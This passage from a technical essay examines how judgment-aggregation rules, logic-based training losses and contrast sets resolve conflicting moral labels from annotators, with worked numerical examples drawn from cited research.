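Another approach is to keep as many majority verdicts as possible. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) lists this among ten rules, as "maxcard Condorcet". The rule is appealing because it overrides as few labels as possible. It also needs only the majority labels, which are all that many datasets contain.

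Choosing the consistent set of verdicts that needs the fewest overrides gives a three-way tie for the hundred annotators. Reversing the majority verdict on Intent, Harm or Wrong takes one override each, so the rule excludes only "no, no, no", which takes two. The rule can't break the tie because it doesn't use the vote counts.

Ignoring the size of majorities can even lead the rule to override a unanimous verdict, as Lang and colleagues showed with a constructed example. A moral version could involve three annotators who agree that a man lied and consider what he owes to each of three friends. For each friend, the first two annotators accept that if he lied, he owes an apology or an explanation, but the first thinks he owes only an apology and the second thinks he owes only an explanation. The third rejects the if–then statement and thinks he owes neither. The group therefore accepts the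 statement, rejects the apology and rejects the explanation, each by two votes to one.

These verdicts contradict "he lied" once for each of the three friends. The designer could override one verdict per friend, for a total of three overrides, or override only "he lied", which makes all three if–then statements trivially true. Under the rule, the verdict is therefore that the man did not lie, although every annotator said that he did.

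### Minimizing total disagreement

The median rule chooses the consistent set of verdicts that has the fewest total disagreements with individual annotators. For the hundred annotators, that set is "yes, no, no", with 124 disagreements. The classifier would label the act harmful but unintended and not wrong, overriding the 60 annotators who said the harm was intended.

A version of this rule came from artificial intelligence, where researchers needed to merge conflicting databases and sensor readings. Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief merging and the discursive dilemma*, adapted a merging method to group judgments and argued that it removes the paradox, because the paradox arises only if contradictory outcomes are among the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* entry, such borrowing led to a class of "distance-based" procedures.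 Excluding contradictory outcomes guarantees consistency, but so would picking one of the four consistent sets at random. The choice among the four depends on the measure of distance, which for the median rule is the number of questions on which two sets of answers differ.

The best case for the median rule that I would expect a designer to cite is a theorem.

 Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, prove that it is the only rule that satisfies three conditions:

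- Smaller majorities give way to larger ones where possible, even when the group treats several separate cases as one big problem.
- If two groups of people separately arrive at the same verdicts, the combined group arrives at them too (reinforcement).
- Adding a very small group to a very large one leaves the large group's views essentially in control (continuity).

The four consistent sets in the example provide the variety of possible answers that the theorem requires. The first condition alone settles the example. "Yes, no, no" keeps majorities of 70 and 66, while the alternatives keep 70 and 60, or 66 and 60.

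Reinforcement is easier to defend if the aim is a compromise among annotators than if their votes are evidence about what is really wrong. Nehring and Pivato distinguish a compromise, which accommodates everyone's views as well as possible, from a consensus, which is what an impartial observer would infer from those views. In a compromise, each disagreement adds to a "burden of compromise", and the median rule minimizes the total. A set of verdicts that minimizes the burden in each of two groups also minimizes it in the combined group, as reinforcement requires. But when votes are treated as evidence, the combined group may support a different conclusion. If one group is unanimous on a question and the other is almost evenly split, together they have a clear but not unanimous majority, which is different evidence from either group's, and an observer might reasonably interpret it differently.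 Nehring and Pivato concede that reinforcement is less compelling here, and propose instead that when some people change their minds, the effect on the result should not depend on what everyone else thinks.

More fundamentally, Slavkovik calls it "highly arguable" whether counting differences is the best measure of distance, because this method gives every question equal weight and ignores the logical connections between them. Someone who moves from "yes, yes, yes" to "yes, no, no" has changed their mind only about Intent, since the verdict on Wrong follows automatically, but the median rule counts two differences.

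Slavkovik describes an alternative, the geodesic distance, that avoids some of these shortcomings. It counts the steps between two consistent sets, where a step goes directly from one set to another if no third set contains everything they agree on. "Yes, yes, yes" is then one step from "yes, no, no" instead of two. For the hundred annotators, the total distances are:

- 74 for "yes, yes, yes"
- 94 for "yes, no, no"
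- 106 for "no, yes, no"
- 126 for "no, no, no"

The verdict is now that the act is wrong. With these three questions, the geodesic distance counts disagreements about Harm and Intent, so minimizing it gives the same result as the premise-based procedure. A designer who chose this distance only to avoid double counting would also have reversed the verdict on the act.

### Starting from the largest majority

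The ranked rule goes through the verdicts from the largest margin down and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. "Not wrong" comes first with 70 votes, then Harm with 66. Intent is next with 60, but the rule rejects it because it contradicts the first two taken together.

The result matches the median rule's, and with these three questions it always will, because the only contradiction the majorities can produce is "yes, yes, no", and both rules resolve it by dropping the smallest majority. Showing a difference between the rules takes a larger example, and Lang and colleagues provide one. The version below restates it as a moral case and leaves out a fifth question that plays no part in the conflict.

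Seventeen annotators judge a man who gave false information about a car to its buyer and to an insurer. They all accept that his conduct was wrong if and only if he acted deliberately and had no excuse. Six think he deliberately misled both and had no excuse, so his conduct was wrong. Four think he deliberately misled both but had an excuse. Seven think he had no excuse but didn't act deliberately. The majority verdicts are that he deliberately misled the buyer (10 to 7), that he deliberately misled the insurer (10 to 7), that he had no excuse (13 to 4), and that his conduct was not wrong (11 to 6). Together, these verdicts contradict the rule that all the annotators accept, and there are three main ways to repair the contradiction.

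| Repair | Majority verdicts overridden | Disagreements added |
|---|---|---|
| His conduct was wrong | 1 | 5 |
| He deliberately misled neither of them | 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| He had an excuse | 1 | 9 |

The median rule condemns him because that outcome has the smallest total, 5. The ranked rule clears him because it accepts "no excuse" and "not wrong" first and then has to reject both claims of deliberate deception. The fewest-override rule leaves a tie between condemning him and finding that he had an excuse.

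The ranked rule appeals to anyone who thinks that a larger majority should never lose to a smaller one. *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (Nehring and Pivato, 2013) defends a similar principle, but it doesn't settle this case, because condemning the man keeps more majorities while clearing him keeps a larger one. The objection to the ranked rule is that one majority can override any number of slightly smaller ones. Here, a single 11-to-6 majority overrides two 10-to-7 majorities.

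Nehring and Pivato describe a family of intermediate rules that transform the margins before adding them up, so that large majorities can count disproportionately. If the designer squares the margins, condemning the man overrides a total of 25 and clearing him overrides 9 + 9 = 18, so the result switches to clearing him, as under the ranked rule.

### What the rules give up

List and Pettit's theorem implies that every consistent procedure must give up some other requirement. These procedures mainly give up independence, the requirement that the verdict on a question depend only on the votes on that question. According to *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, a rule that keeps independence, treats all annotators and all statements alike, and never rejects a statement because it gained votes must accept a statement whenever it reaches some fixed number of votes. If that number is high, as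 with the two-thirds threshold, some questions can go unanswered.

The example shows the loss of independence. If ten of the 36 people who accepted only Harm now reject it, Harm falls to 56 votes and a margin of 12, while Intent still has 60 votes and a margin of 20. The median and ranked rules then override Harm instead of Intent. The final verdict on Intent changes from no to yes, although nobody changed their answer about Intent.

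The premise-based procedure violates independence only for Wrong. The conclusion-based procedure satisfies independence as long as it gives a verdict only on Wrong, but violates it for Harm and Intent once the designer adds verdicts on those two. Lang and colleagues report that the fewest-override, median and ranked rules all violate independence.

Two other properties are easier to satisfy. Majority preservation means that if the majority verdicts are already consistent, the rule returns them unchanged. Monotonicity means that a winning verdict still wins if it gains a supporter. Lang and colleagues prove that the fewest-override, median and ranked rules have both properties. In the example, the premise-based and completed conclusion-based procedures also have both. The bare conclusion-based procedure cannot preserve all the majorities, because it returns only one verdict.

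Not every rule in the taxonomy is monotonic. One rule makes the majorities consistent by changing as few individual answers as possible, as someone might when cleaning a dataset. In the example, it would change ten annotators' answers on Intent from yes to no, which leaves Intent tied and removes the contradiction. But Lang and colleagues found a case with 16 questions in which, under this rule, one more vote for a winning verdict turns its win into a tie.

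The three rules that share these properties differ in whether they can override a unanimous verdict. The ranked rule never does, because unanimous verdicts come first and cannot contradict each other. The median rule can override one, as in the example of the man who lied, where "he lied" has a margin of 3 and each of the other verdicts has a margin of 1. With three friends, the median rule ties, and with a fourth, its result is that he didn't lie. The premise-based procedure can also override a unanimous verdict if there are at least three reasons, as it did with the employees and the safety device.

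The median rule satisfies reinforcement, but the ranked and fewest-override rules don't. If a company collects its labels in two batches and the ranked rule selects the same verdicts for each, it may still select different verdicts when the company combines the batches.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, suggest that designers can use properties like these to justify an automated system's decisions. They study votes that rank options, such as what a car should do when its brakes fail, and find conditions under which many well-known voting rules choose the same option. When those conditions hold, the justification depends little on which rule the designer picked. The hundred annotators are a harder case, because a designer who cites the importance of reasons and one who cites the burden of compromise reach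 opposite verdicts on the act.

### Giving some questions more weight

The median rule doesn't have to count every question equally. Nehring and Pivato think that equal weights for reasons and conclusions would be "quite arbitrary", since the two play different roles. They let each question have a weight, which is high if the designer is very unwilling to overrule the majority on it. The cost of reversing a verdict is then its weight times its margin. (Constraint solvers use weights in a similar way.)

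If Wrong has a weight of 1, and Harm and Intent share a weight w, the penalty is 20w for reversing Intent, 32w for reversing Harm, and 40 for reversing Wrong.

| w | Reverse Intent | Reverse Harm | Reverse Wrong | Final verdict on the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 32 | 40 | not wrong |
| 1.5 | 30 | 48 | 40 | not wrong |
| 2 | 40 | 64 | 40 | tie |
| 2.5 | 50 | 80 | 40 | wrong |

Once a vote on Intent counts more than twice as much as a vote on Wrong, the repair that departs least from the weighted votes is to reverse Wrong. The classifier then condemns the act, although 70% of the annotators said it was not wrong. Nehring and Pivato treat the premise-based procedure as the extreme case, in which votes on the conclusion have zero weight. In this example, any Intent weight above the twofold threshold gives the same result.

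The designer can also make Harm give way by setting the weight of Intent to 1.7 and keeping the other two at 1. The penalties for overriding the verdicts are then 34 for Intent, 32 for Harm and 40 for Wrong. So each of the three majority verdicts gives way under some fairly moderate set of weights.

The threshold of 2 is specific to this act because it is the margin on Wrong divided by the margin on Intent, or 40/20. If the margin on Intent had been 4, the threshold would have been 10. A designer who sets w to 3 for a whole dataset will therefore let the reasons prevail for some acts and the conclusion for others, depending on the vote margins.

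### Changing the result by changing the questions

A designer can also influence the result by choosing which questions to ask, without changing the weights or anyone's opinions. This is called agenda manipulation. A rule that satisfied independence would be immune to it, because other questions couldn't affect a verdict. Procedures that give up independence are vulnerable to it, even when the designer has no bad intentions.

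The result of the premise-based procedure depends on how the designer divides up the reasons. If the designer asks separate questions about Harm and Intent, both get a majority and the procedure classifies the act as wrong. If the designer instead asks the single question "Did the person intentionally cause harm?", only the 30 people who accept both will say yes, and the procedure classifies the act as not wrong. The conclusion-based procedure avoids this problem for Wrong, but someone must first decide that Wrong is the conclusion.

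Dropping a question can also change which majority verdicts are overridden. If the designer never asks about Harm, "intended" and "not wrong" are compatible, because the act might have been harmless. The median and ranked rules then both keep the majority verdict on Intent, which they would otherwise have overridden.

The case of the man who misled the buyer and the insurer shows how an extra question can change a moral verdict. When the designer asks about both deceptions, the median rule condemns him, because clearing him adds six disagreements and condemning him adds five. If the designer asks only about the buyer, clearing him adds just three, so the median rule clears him, even though the seventeen annotators' beliefs are the same in both cases.

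Under the median rule, repeating a question has the same effect as giving it more weight, because the rule counts each copy separately. Exact repetition doesn't affect the ranked rule in the hundred-annotator example, because every copy of Intent still has 60 votes and still comes last. Suppose a team adds two rewordings each of the Harm and Intent questions to make the classifier more robust, and each annotator answers all versions of a question the same way. Reversing Intent now adds 60 disagreements with the annotators' answers and reversing Harm adds 96, while reversing Wrong still adds 40, so the median rule reverses Wrong and condemns the act.

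## Training with a loss built from logical rules

A designer can keep the conflicting labels and add a logic loss, a consistency penalty computed from a logical formula and the model's probabilities, instead of running a vote before training. No one then chooses which majority verdict to override. Gradient descent moves each output according to the slope of the loss, so which verdict is overridden depends on the arithmetic of the formula.

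The two main kinds are semantic losses, which measure how likely the model's outputs are to satisfy the rule, and fuzzy losses, which treat the outputs as degrees of truth and replace words like "and" and "if" with arithmetic. They are easiest to compare on a model that has learned the hundred annotators' vote shares perfectly, so that it gives 0.66 for Harm, 0.60 for Intent and 0.30 for Wrong.

### The probability of satisfying the rule

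Imagine drawing a yes or a no for each question separately, using the model's probabilities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined the semantic loss, up to a constant factor, as

semantic loss = −ln(probability that the drawn answers satisfy the rule).

Under the rule, an act is Wrong exactly when Harm and Intent both hold. The probability of drawing "yes" for Harm, Intent and Wrong is 0.66 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.1188. Adding the probabilities of the other three consistent sets of answers gives 0.5416. The loss is the negative natural log of that total, about 0.613.

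| Harm, Intent, Wrong | Annotators | Separate draws | Separate draws that satisfy the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 30% | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| yes, no, no | 36% | 18.5% | 34.1% |
| no, yes, no | 30% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| no, no, no | 4% | 9.5% | 17.6% |
| any contradictory set | 0% | 45.8% | – |

The last column uses only the draws that satisfy the rule, which statisticians call conditioning on the rule. Among these draws, the probability of yes is 0.561 for Harm, 0.483 for Intent and 0.219 for Wrong. Intent is now below one half, so the verdicts are "yes, no, no", which overrides the 60 annotators who said the harm was intended.

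If each output comes from a sigmoid (the function that turns a model's raw score into a probability), the slope of the semantic loss with respect to a raw score is the output's current probability minus its conditional probability. A small training step on this loss alone therefore lowers all three scores, in the proportions 0.099 for Harm, 0.117 for Intent and 0.081 for Wrong.

Conditioning doesn't always remove the contradiction, though. Suppose 40 annotators accept both Harm and Intent, 30 accept only Harm and 30 accept only Intent. The shares are 0.70 for Harm, 0.70 for Intent and 0.40 for both. Conditioning changes them to 0.641, 0.641 and 0.390. Every remaining draw obeys the rule, but rounding their averages to yes or no at one half still gives "yes, yes, no", the same contradiction as the annotators' majority verdicts.

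### How the weight changes the verdict

In practice the task loss pulls the outputs back towards the labels, and the result depends on λ. Suppose the designer trains on the vote shares and adds λ times the semantic loss. For a model that is free to choose its three outputs for this act, the lowest total loss is at these values:

| λ | Harm | Intent | Wrong | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.30 | yes, yes, no |
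| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | yes, yes, no |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.19 | yes, no, no |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.12 | no, no, no |

The answer for Intent changes to "no" once λ passes about 0.75, and the answer for Harm does the same at about 1.55. A designer who sets λ that high as a precaution therefore gets "no, no, no", which overrides two majorities when overriding one would have been enough. It is also the consistent set furthest from the annotators' answers, while the median rule picks the closest, "yes, no, no".

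Training on the majority labels instead of the shares produces a tie. With λ = 2, the model can keep Harm and Intent at 1 and raise Wrong to two thirds, or keep Wrong at 0 and lower either Harm or Intent to one third. All three options have a total loss of 1.910, the lowest possible. The majority labels omit the vote counts that could break the tie, so the outcome depends on something like the model's starting point or what it has learned from other acts.

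Xu and colleagues' experiments also show a trade-off between single answers and whole sets. In one, a small network had to find the shortest path through a four-by-four grid by marking each link as on or off the path. In another, it had to predict how people rank four kinds of sushi from how they rank six others.

| Task and loss | Single answers correct | Whole sets correct | Sets that satisfy the rule |
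|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, task loss only | 85.91% | 5.62% | 6.99% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 83.14% | 28.51% | 69.89% |
| Sushi, task loss only | 75.78% | 1.01% | 2.72% |
| Sushi, with semantic loss | 72.43% | 13.59% | 55.28% |

Training with the semantic loss produces far more valid sets of answers, but accuracy on single answers falls by about three percentage points. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to the semantic loss working against the ordinary cross-entropy. Their labels were always consistent, however, because every labelled path was a real path. If majority labels conflicted, some of the lost accuracy would come from answers where the classifier overrides the majority verdict.

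### A contradiction that no annotator holds

The loss is 0.613 for these annotators even though none of them breaks the rule, because it treats the three answers as if they were drawn separately. Separate draws give "harmful, intended, not wrong", which breaks the rule, a probability of 0.66 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 27.7%, more than any other set of answers.

A model that assigns a probability to each whole set of verdicts could match the annotators' column in the table exactly. All the probability would be on consistent sets, so its semantic loss would be zero and no value of λ would change its probabilities. However, the model would have to cover eight possible sets of answers for three yes/no questions and more than a million for twenty.

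Most systems of this kind therefore assume that the outputs are independent given the input. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) criticized that assumption in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, using the example of a traffic light. A model predicts that the red and green lights are both on, which a rule forbids. The rule allows only red, only green, or neither to be on. With independent outputs, however, the model can satisfy the rule fully only by becoming certain that red is off or certain that green is off, so it can't split its probability between "only red" and "only green".

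They prove that this happens with any rule. A model with independent outputs minimizes the semantic loss only when it is certain of enough answers to guarantee that the rule holds. In the example of the hundred annotators, it can do this in three minimal ways: by being certain of "no Harm" and "not Wrong", of "no Intent" and "not Wrong", or of "yes" on all three questions. Each requires certainty about a question that divides the annotators. The "no, no, no" result at λ = 2 is a move toward such certainty, because the model lowers Harm and Intent together to make "both" unlikely.

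Other researchers dispute how much the independence assumption matters. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) traces the criticism to a non-standard version of the semantic loss that leaves out negative examples. It also reports experiments in which independence helped learning by avoiding a "winner-take-all" effect that appears when a model learns from sets of alternative labels. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) takes a middle position. Independent outputs can express the truth only if the input settles every answer, and even then the model may fail to learn it. A self-driving car's partly blocked view, for example, leaves some answers open.

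I think the reply is reasonable for recognizing digits but doesn't help much here.

Unlike an image of a seven, which has a right answer, a text about a harmful act may leave out what the person intended, and annotators who agree on the facts may still disagree about the morals. If a designer wants the outputs to represent that disagreement, the independence assumption fails however well the model learns. This is less of a concern if the designer believes that every description has one correct verdict, but in that case vote shares are the wrong target.

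### Replacing "and" and "if" with arithmetic

In a fuzzy loss, a value of 0.66 for Harm instead means that "the act was harmful" is true to degree 0.66, and the designer picks functions that compute the truth of a whole rule from the truth of its parts. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares many such functions. Three common pairs are below, where a and b are the parts of an "and", and p and q are the condition and conclusion of "if p, then q".

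| Name | "a and b" | "if p, then q" |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach, with product | a × b | 1 − p + p × q |
| Kleene-Dienes, with minimum | the smaller of a and b | the larger of 1 − p and q |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | 1 − p + q, but at most 1 |

All three agree with ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1, but they give different results for values in between. The next table applies them to one half of the annotators' rule, "if Harm and Intent, then Wrong". Each slope is the change in the rule's truth value per unit change in one output, and training moves the outputs in the direction that makes the rule truer.

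| Name | Truth of the rule | Slope on Harm | Slope on Intent | Slope on Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach, with product | 0.723 | −0.42 | −0.462 | +0.396 |
| Kleene-Dienes, with minimum | 0.40 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Reichenbach form pushes Harm and Intent down and Wrong up. Intent has the steepest slope and is closest to one half, so its verdict flips first. If nothing else constrained the outputs and training followed these slopes in tiny steps, it would stop only when Intent reached 0, with Harm at 0.28 and Wrong at 0.64. The verdicts would then be "not harmful, not intended, wrong", which would reverse all three majorities and break the other half of the annotators' rule, that only intended harm is wrong.

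Van Krieken and colleagues describe a similar overshoot with the rule that ravens are black. A model that starts at 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" could finish at 0.3 and 1. The probability of "black" rises to 1 because the bird was probably a raven, even though the model now gives "raven" a low probability.

The Kleene-Dienes form changes one output at a time. It compares the weaker reason with the conclusion and changes whichever has the smaller majority. Here that is Intent, so the result agrees with the median rule. If 45% of the annotators had called the act wrong, rather than 30%, it would have raised Wrong instead. Van Krieken and colleagues consider such all-or-nothing choices brittle, because a tiny change in the inputs can switch the correction from one output to another.

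Unlike the semantic loss, a fuzzy loss can change when the same rule is written in a different but logically equivalent way. Xu and colleagues ran into this when they compared their semantic loss with two fuzzy versions of the rule "exactly one answer is true". One version always had a truth value of 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the model learned nothing from either.

### The contradiction appears at the cut-off

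A short proof shows that the Łukasiewicz result holds for any group of annotators who each obey the rule.

Let h, i and w be the shares who accept Harm, Intent and Wrong. A share 1 − h rejects Harm and a share 1 − i rejects Intent, so at most (1 − h) + (1 − i) reject at least one of them. Everyone else accepts both, and that is at least h + i − 1. Each of those people also accepts Wrong, because they obey the rule. Therefore

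w ≥ h + i − 1.

The Łukasiewicz value of "Harm and Intent" is h + i − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The conclusion is always at least as true as this condition, so the rule has a truth value of 1 and all the slopes are zero. For the hundred annotators, h + i − 1 is 0.26 and w is 0.30.

So a designer who trains on the vote shares can add this loss with any weight and get the same shares back. The shares contain no inconsistency to repair until someone turns them into majority verdicts by cutting them at one half.

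Van Krieken and colleagues would count this as a weakness, since a model learns nothing from a loss with no slope. For a moral classifier it can be an advantage, because the loss can penalize some of the model's mistakes without penalizing a genuine split among the annotators. In the earlier example, where the model gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the labels are all yes, h + i − 1 is 0.7, above the 0.4 for Wrong. No group of consistent annotators could produce those numbers, and the Łukasiewicz slopes would push Wrong up and the other two down. The loss doesn't penalize every mistake, though. When 15 of 60 people carelessly answered no on Wrong, the shares were 0.60, 0.60 and 0.45, which a consistent group could also have produced.

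The advantage disappears if the designer trains on majority labels. Harm and Intent are then 1 and Wrong is 0, so the rule's truth value is 0, and the Łukasiewicz form produces gradients of equal size for all three outputs.

How the designer writes the other half of the rule also matters. "If Wrong, then Harm" and "if Wrong, then Intent" are both fully true of the annotators' shares, because nobody accepts Wrong without accepting the other two. The combined rule, "if Wrong, then Harm and Intent", has a Łukasiewicz truth value of only 0.96. Training on it would lower Wrong and raise Harm and Intent slightly, making the original contradiction worse.

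Raising the cut-off for Harm and Intent protects the first half of the rule but can violate the second. Suppose the classifier reports each of them only above 75%. Whenever it reports both, more than half of the annotators must accept both, so Wrong is also above one half and the first half of the rule holds. But if 60 annotators accept everything and 40 reject everything, the verdicts are "not harmful, not intended, wrong".

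### Satisfying a rule by denying its condition

A model can satisfy "if this is a raven, it is black" by never classifying anything as a raven. He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call a logic loss's tendency to encourage this "implication bias". Formally, a loss has this bias if, even when the condition is close to false, there is some value of the conclusion at which making the condition falser makes the rule truer. All three fuzzy forms above meet this definition.

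He and colleagues demonstrated it with coloured shapes. Their data had four clusters: blue circles, green squares, red triangles and grey stars. They trained a small network to predict colour and shape, gave it labels only for the shapes, and added a Reichenbach loss for a single rule, either "if blue, then circle" or "if circle, then blue". Both rules are true of the data. The network got the colours right before this training, but afterwards it no longer predicted blue for anything. In one of the two runs it also got shapes wrong, even though it had labels for them.

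Most of the damage came from examples to which the rule doesn't apply. Suppose a model scores 1,000 acts under the rule "if intentional harm, then wrong", with one output, p, for the condition and another, q, for the conclusion. For 990 ordinary acts, such as buying bread, both outputs are 0.05. For the other 10, which look like intentional harm, p is 0.9 and q is 0.3. In the Reichenbach form, the slope is −(1 − q) on the condition and p on the conclusion.

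| | Push on the condition | Push on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary act | 0.95 down | 0.05 up |
| Each suspicious act | 0.70 down | 0.90 up |
| All 1,000 acts | 947.5 down | 58.5 up |

Only about 6% of the total gradient goes towards raising the scores for wrongness. The rest goes towards lowering the scores for intentional harm, and almost all of that comes from ordinary acts such as buying bread. Each ordinary act has a loss of only 0.0475 but a large gradient. Sigmoids shrink the gradient near 0 and 1, but the ordinary acts still dominate because there are so many of them. A semantic loss with independent outputs has the same problem, because for a rule of this form it is minus the logarithm of the Reichenbach value.

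Van Krieken and colleagues measured this split in a small training run. They used images of handwritten digits, 1% of them labeled, and rules such as "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit". Without rules, the network recognized 95.2% of the test images.

| Form of "if" | Share of the push on the conclusion | Pushes on the conclusion that were right | Pushes on the condition that were right | Accuracy |
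|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 9% | 73% | 98% | 96.3% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 8% | 82% | 98% | 95.7% |
| Łukasiewicz | 50% | 7% | 93% | 96.0% |
| Gödel | 100% | 5% | – | 90.5% |

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) reports an earlier set of runs in which the shares for the first three forms were 8%, 10% and 50%, so the imbalance appeared in more than one experiment.

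The table also suggests that the bias can help. The Gödel form, which never adjusts the condition, made the network worse than having no rules. Two random images rarely both show a zero, so making the condition false is usually the right correction. That rarity also makes 98% less impressive than it looks, since Van Krieken and colleagues calculate that they could be confident of beating random guesses only above 99%.

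### Giving less weight to irrelevant cases

He and colleagues address this by reweighting the cases. An irrelevant case usually has a low loss, so they reduce the influence of low losses by ignoring every loss below a threshold, squaring every loss, or squaring only the losses below the threshold. Squaring reduces that influence because it multiplies the slope by twice the loss, which is close to zero for an irrelevant case such as people buying bread.

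If the loss for the thousand acts is 1 minus the truth of the rule, a threshold of 0.1 removes all the ordinary acts and raises the share of the push that goes to the conclusion from 6% to 56%. Squaring the loss raises that share only to 14%, because 990 small pushes still add up.

The remedy was very effective in one experiment. He and colleagues arranged pictures into addition problems, so that each kind of picture stood for a digit, and gave the network one labelled picture of each of the ten kinds. Its accuracy was 19% with an ordinary fuzzy loss, 68% with a semantic loss and 86% with the threshold method. (They conclude that squaring alone is the weakest of the three methods, but it also reached 86% here, and the mixed method reached 83%.)

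The gains were tiny in a second experiment with rules such as "if it is a shark, it is a fish". With ten labelled images per class, accuracy was 45.2% with no rules and 45.6% with the best reweighted loss. He and colleagues attributed this to weaker rules. A sum and one digit determine the other digit, but knowing that something is a fish doesn't tell you which fish. "If intentional harm, then wrong" is much more like the shark rule, because an act can be wrong for many reasons and learning that it is wrong doesn't tell you which one applies. I therefore expect most moral rules to produce similarly small gains.

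Another possible fix is to make the rule run both ways, so that the model can't deny the condition without also denying the conclusion. He et al. tried this and found it didn't help when their list of rules was incomplete, because it added false information. The rule "wrong exactly when harmful and intended" would likewise add false information for any annotator who thinks negligence is wrong.

### What the bias would do to moral verdicts

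None of these experiments used moral labels. Xu and colleagues worked with images, grid paths and sushi rankings, and the studies of fuzzy losses and implication bias used images and coloured shapes. The experiments are also fairly old and used small networks. Researchers have since studied logical consistency in language models. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) cites Xu and colleagues' paper. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) cites *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, ICLR 2025) and a "pseudo-semantic loss" for models that generate text piece by piece.

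The following prediction is an inference from the slopes, not a finding. If a designer applied "if intentional harm, then wrong" to a large collection of unlabelled acts, the model would mostly learn to predict intentional harm less often, and only slightly to label more acts wrong. Its global violation rate would fall, but its conditional rate might not improve at all.

The pattern changes if Harm and Intent are separate outputs joined by a product, because the slope on each is multiplied by the value of the other. An example about buying bread then has almost no effect on either output, but an accident can have a large effect on Intent. If the model gives 0.9 for Harm and 0.05 for both Intent and Wrong, the slope on Intent is −0.855. A dataset full of accidents would therefore train the model to give low values for Intent, and one full of failed attempts to hurt people would train it to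 give low values for Harm.

Majority labels for Harm and Intent on every act would partly counteract implication bias, because the task loss would penalize departures from them. He et al. say the bias may not be a problem when the rules are complete, the labels are plentiful and the training method is robust. The risk is greatest when the designer uses rules to make up for missing labels, which is the main reason to use a logic loss.

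The bias can also work against the accused. Under the rule "if it was self-defence, then it was not wrong", the easy way to satisfy the loss is to predict that it was not self-defence, so the classifier fails to recognise an excuse. Rewriting the rule as "if it was wrong, then it was not self-defence" changes nothing in the Reichenbach, Kleene-Dienes and Łukasiewicz forms, because they give both versions the same truth value and the same slopes.

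## Training on contrast sets and paired cases

A designer can train for consistency without writing a formula by listing pairs of cases that should get the same verdict and penalizing the model when its answers differ. This suits a rule such as "treat like cases alike", because nobody can write down every difference that doesn't matter, but people can often recognize one when they see it. Similar lists can also test a finished model, and contrast sets were first developed for testing.

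### Building the set

A model can do well on a test without understanding the task, because test questions tend to share the quirks of the training questions. If nearly every wrong act in a dataset contains the word "stole", a model that only looks for "stole" will get a high score. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed taking a question from the test set, making a small edit that changes the right answer, and recording the new answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and the model passes only if it gets all of them right. The person editing shouldn't look at any model's answers first, because the edits would then target that model's weaknesses.

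Gardner and colleagues mostly wanted edits that change the answer, but a designer who cares about consistency also needs edits that don't. For example, driving a friend to the airport shouldn't become wrong because it happens in the morning, but it might if the driver doesn't bring a licence. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that Delphi handled both edits sensibly, calling the morning drive "considerate" and the drive without a licence "irresponsible".

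Contrast sets are fairly quick to make. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take about 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues made sets for ten existing datasets and tested models that were at or near the state of the art in 2020. Three of the results are below.

| Task | Original questions correct | Edited questions correct | Whole sets correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
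| Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is this sentence true of two images? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

People scored 94.3% on a sample of the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edited versions weren't simply harder. The models tested are long out of date, and none of the ten datasets was about morality. As Gardner and colleagues point out, a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong, but it can't confirm that the boundary is right, because nobody can write every possible edit.

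### Who decides that an edit matters

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets, because they know best what it should test and would find that hard to explain to crowd workers. This works for film reviews, where everyone agrees that changing "it all fails miserably" to praise makes the review positive. But knowing a moral dataset well doesn't make someone an authority on which details are morally relevant.

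Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the view of Delphi's designers that "being in a hurry" should never excuse running a red light. Most people would probably agree, but the article adds that people might overlook the offence in an emergency. Someone rushing to a job interview and someone driving a bleeding passenger to hospital are both in a hurry, but only the second is in an emergency, so whoever writes the contrast set has to say where a hurry becomes an emergency.

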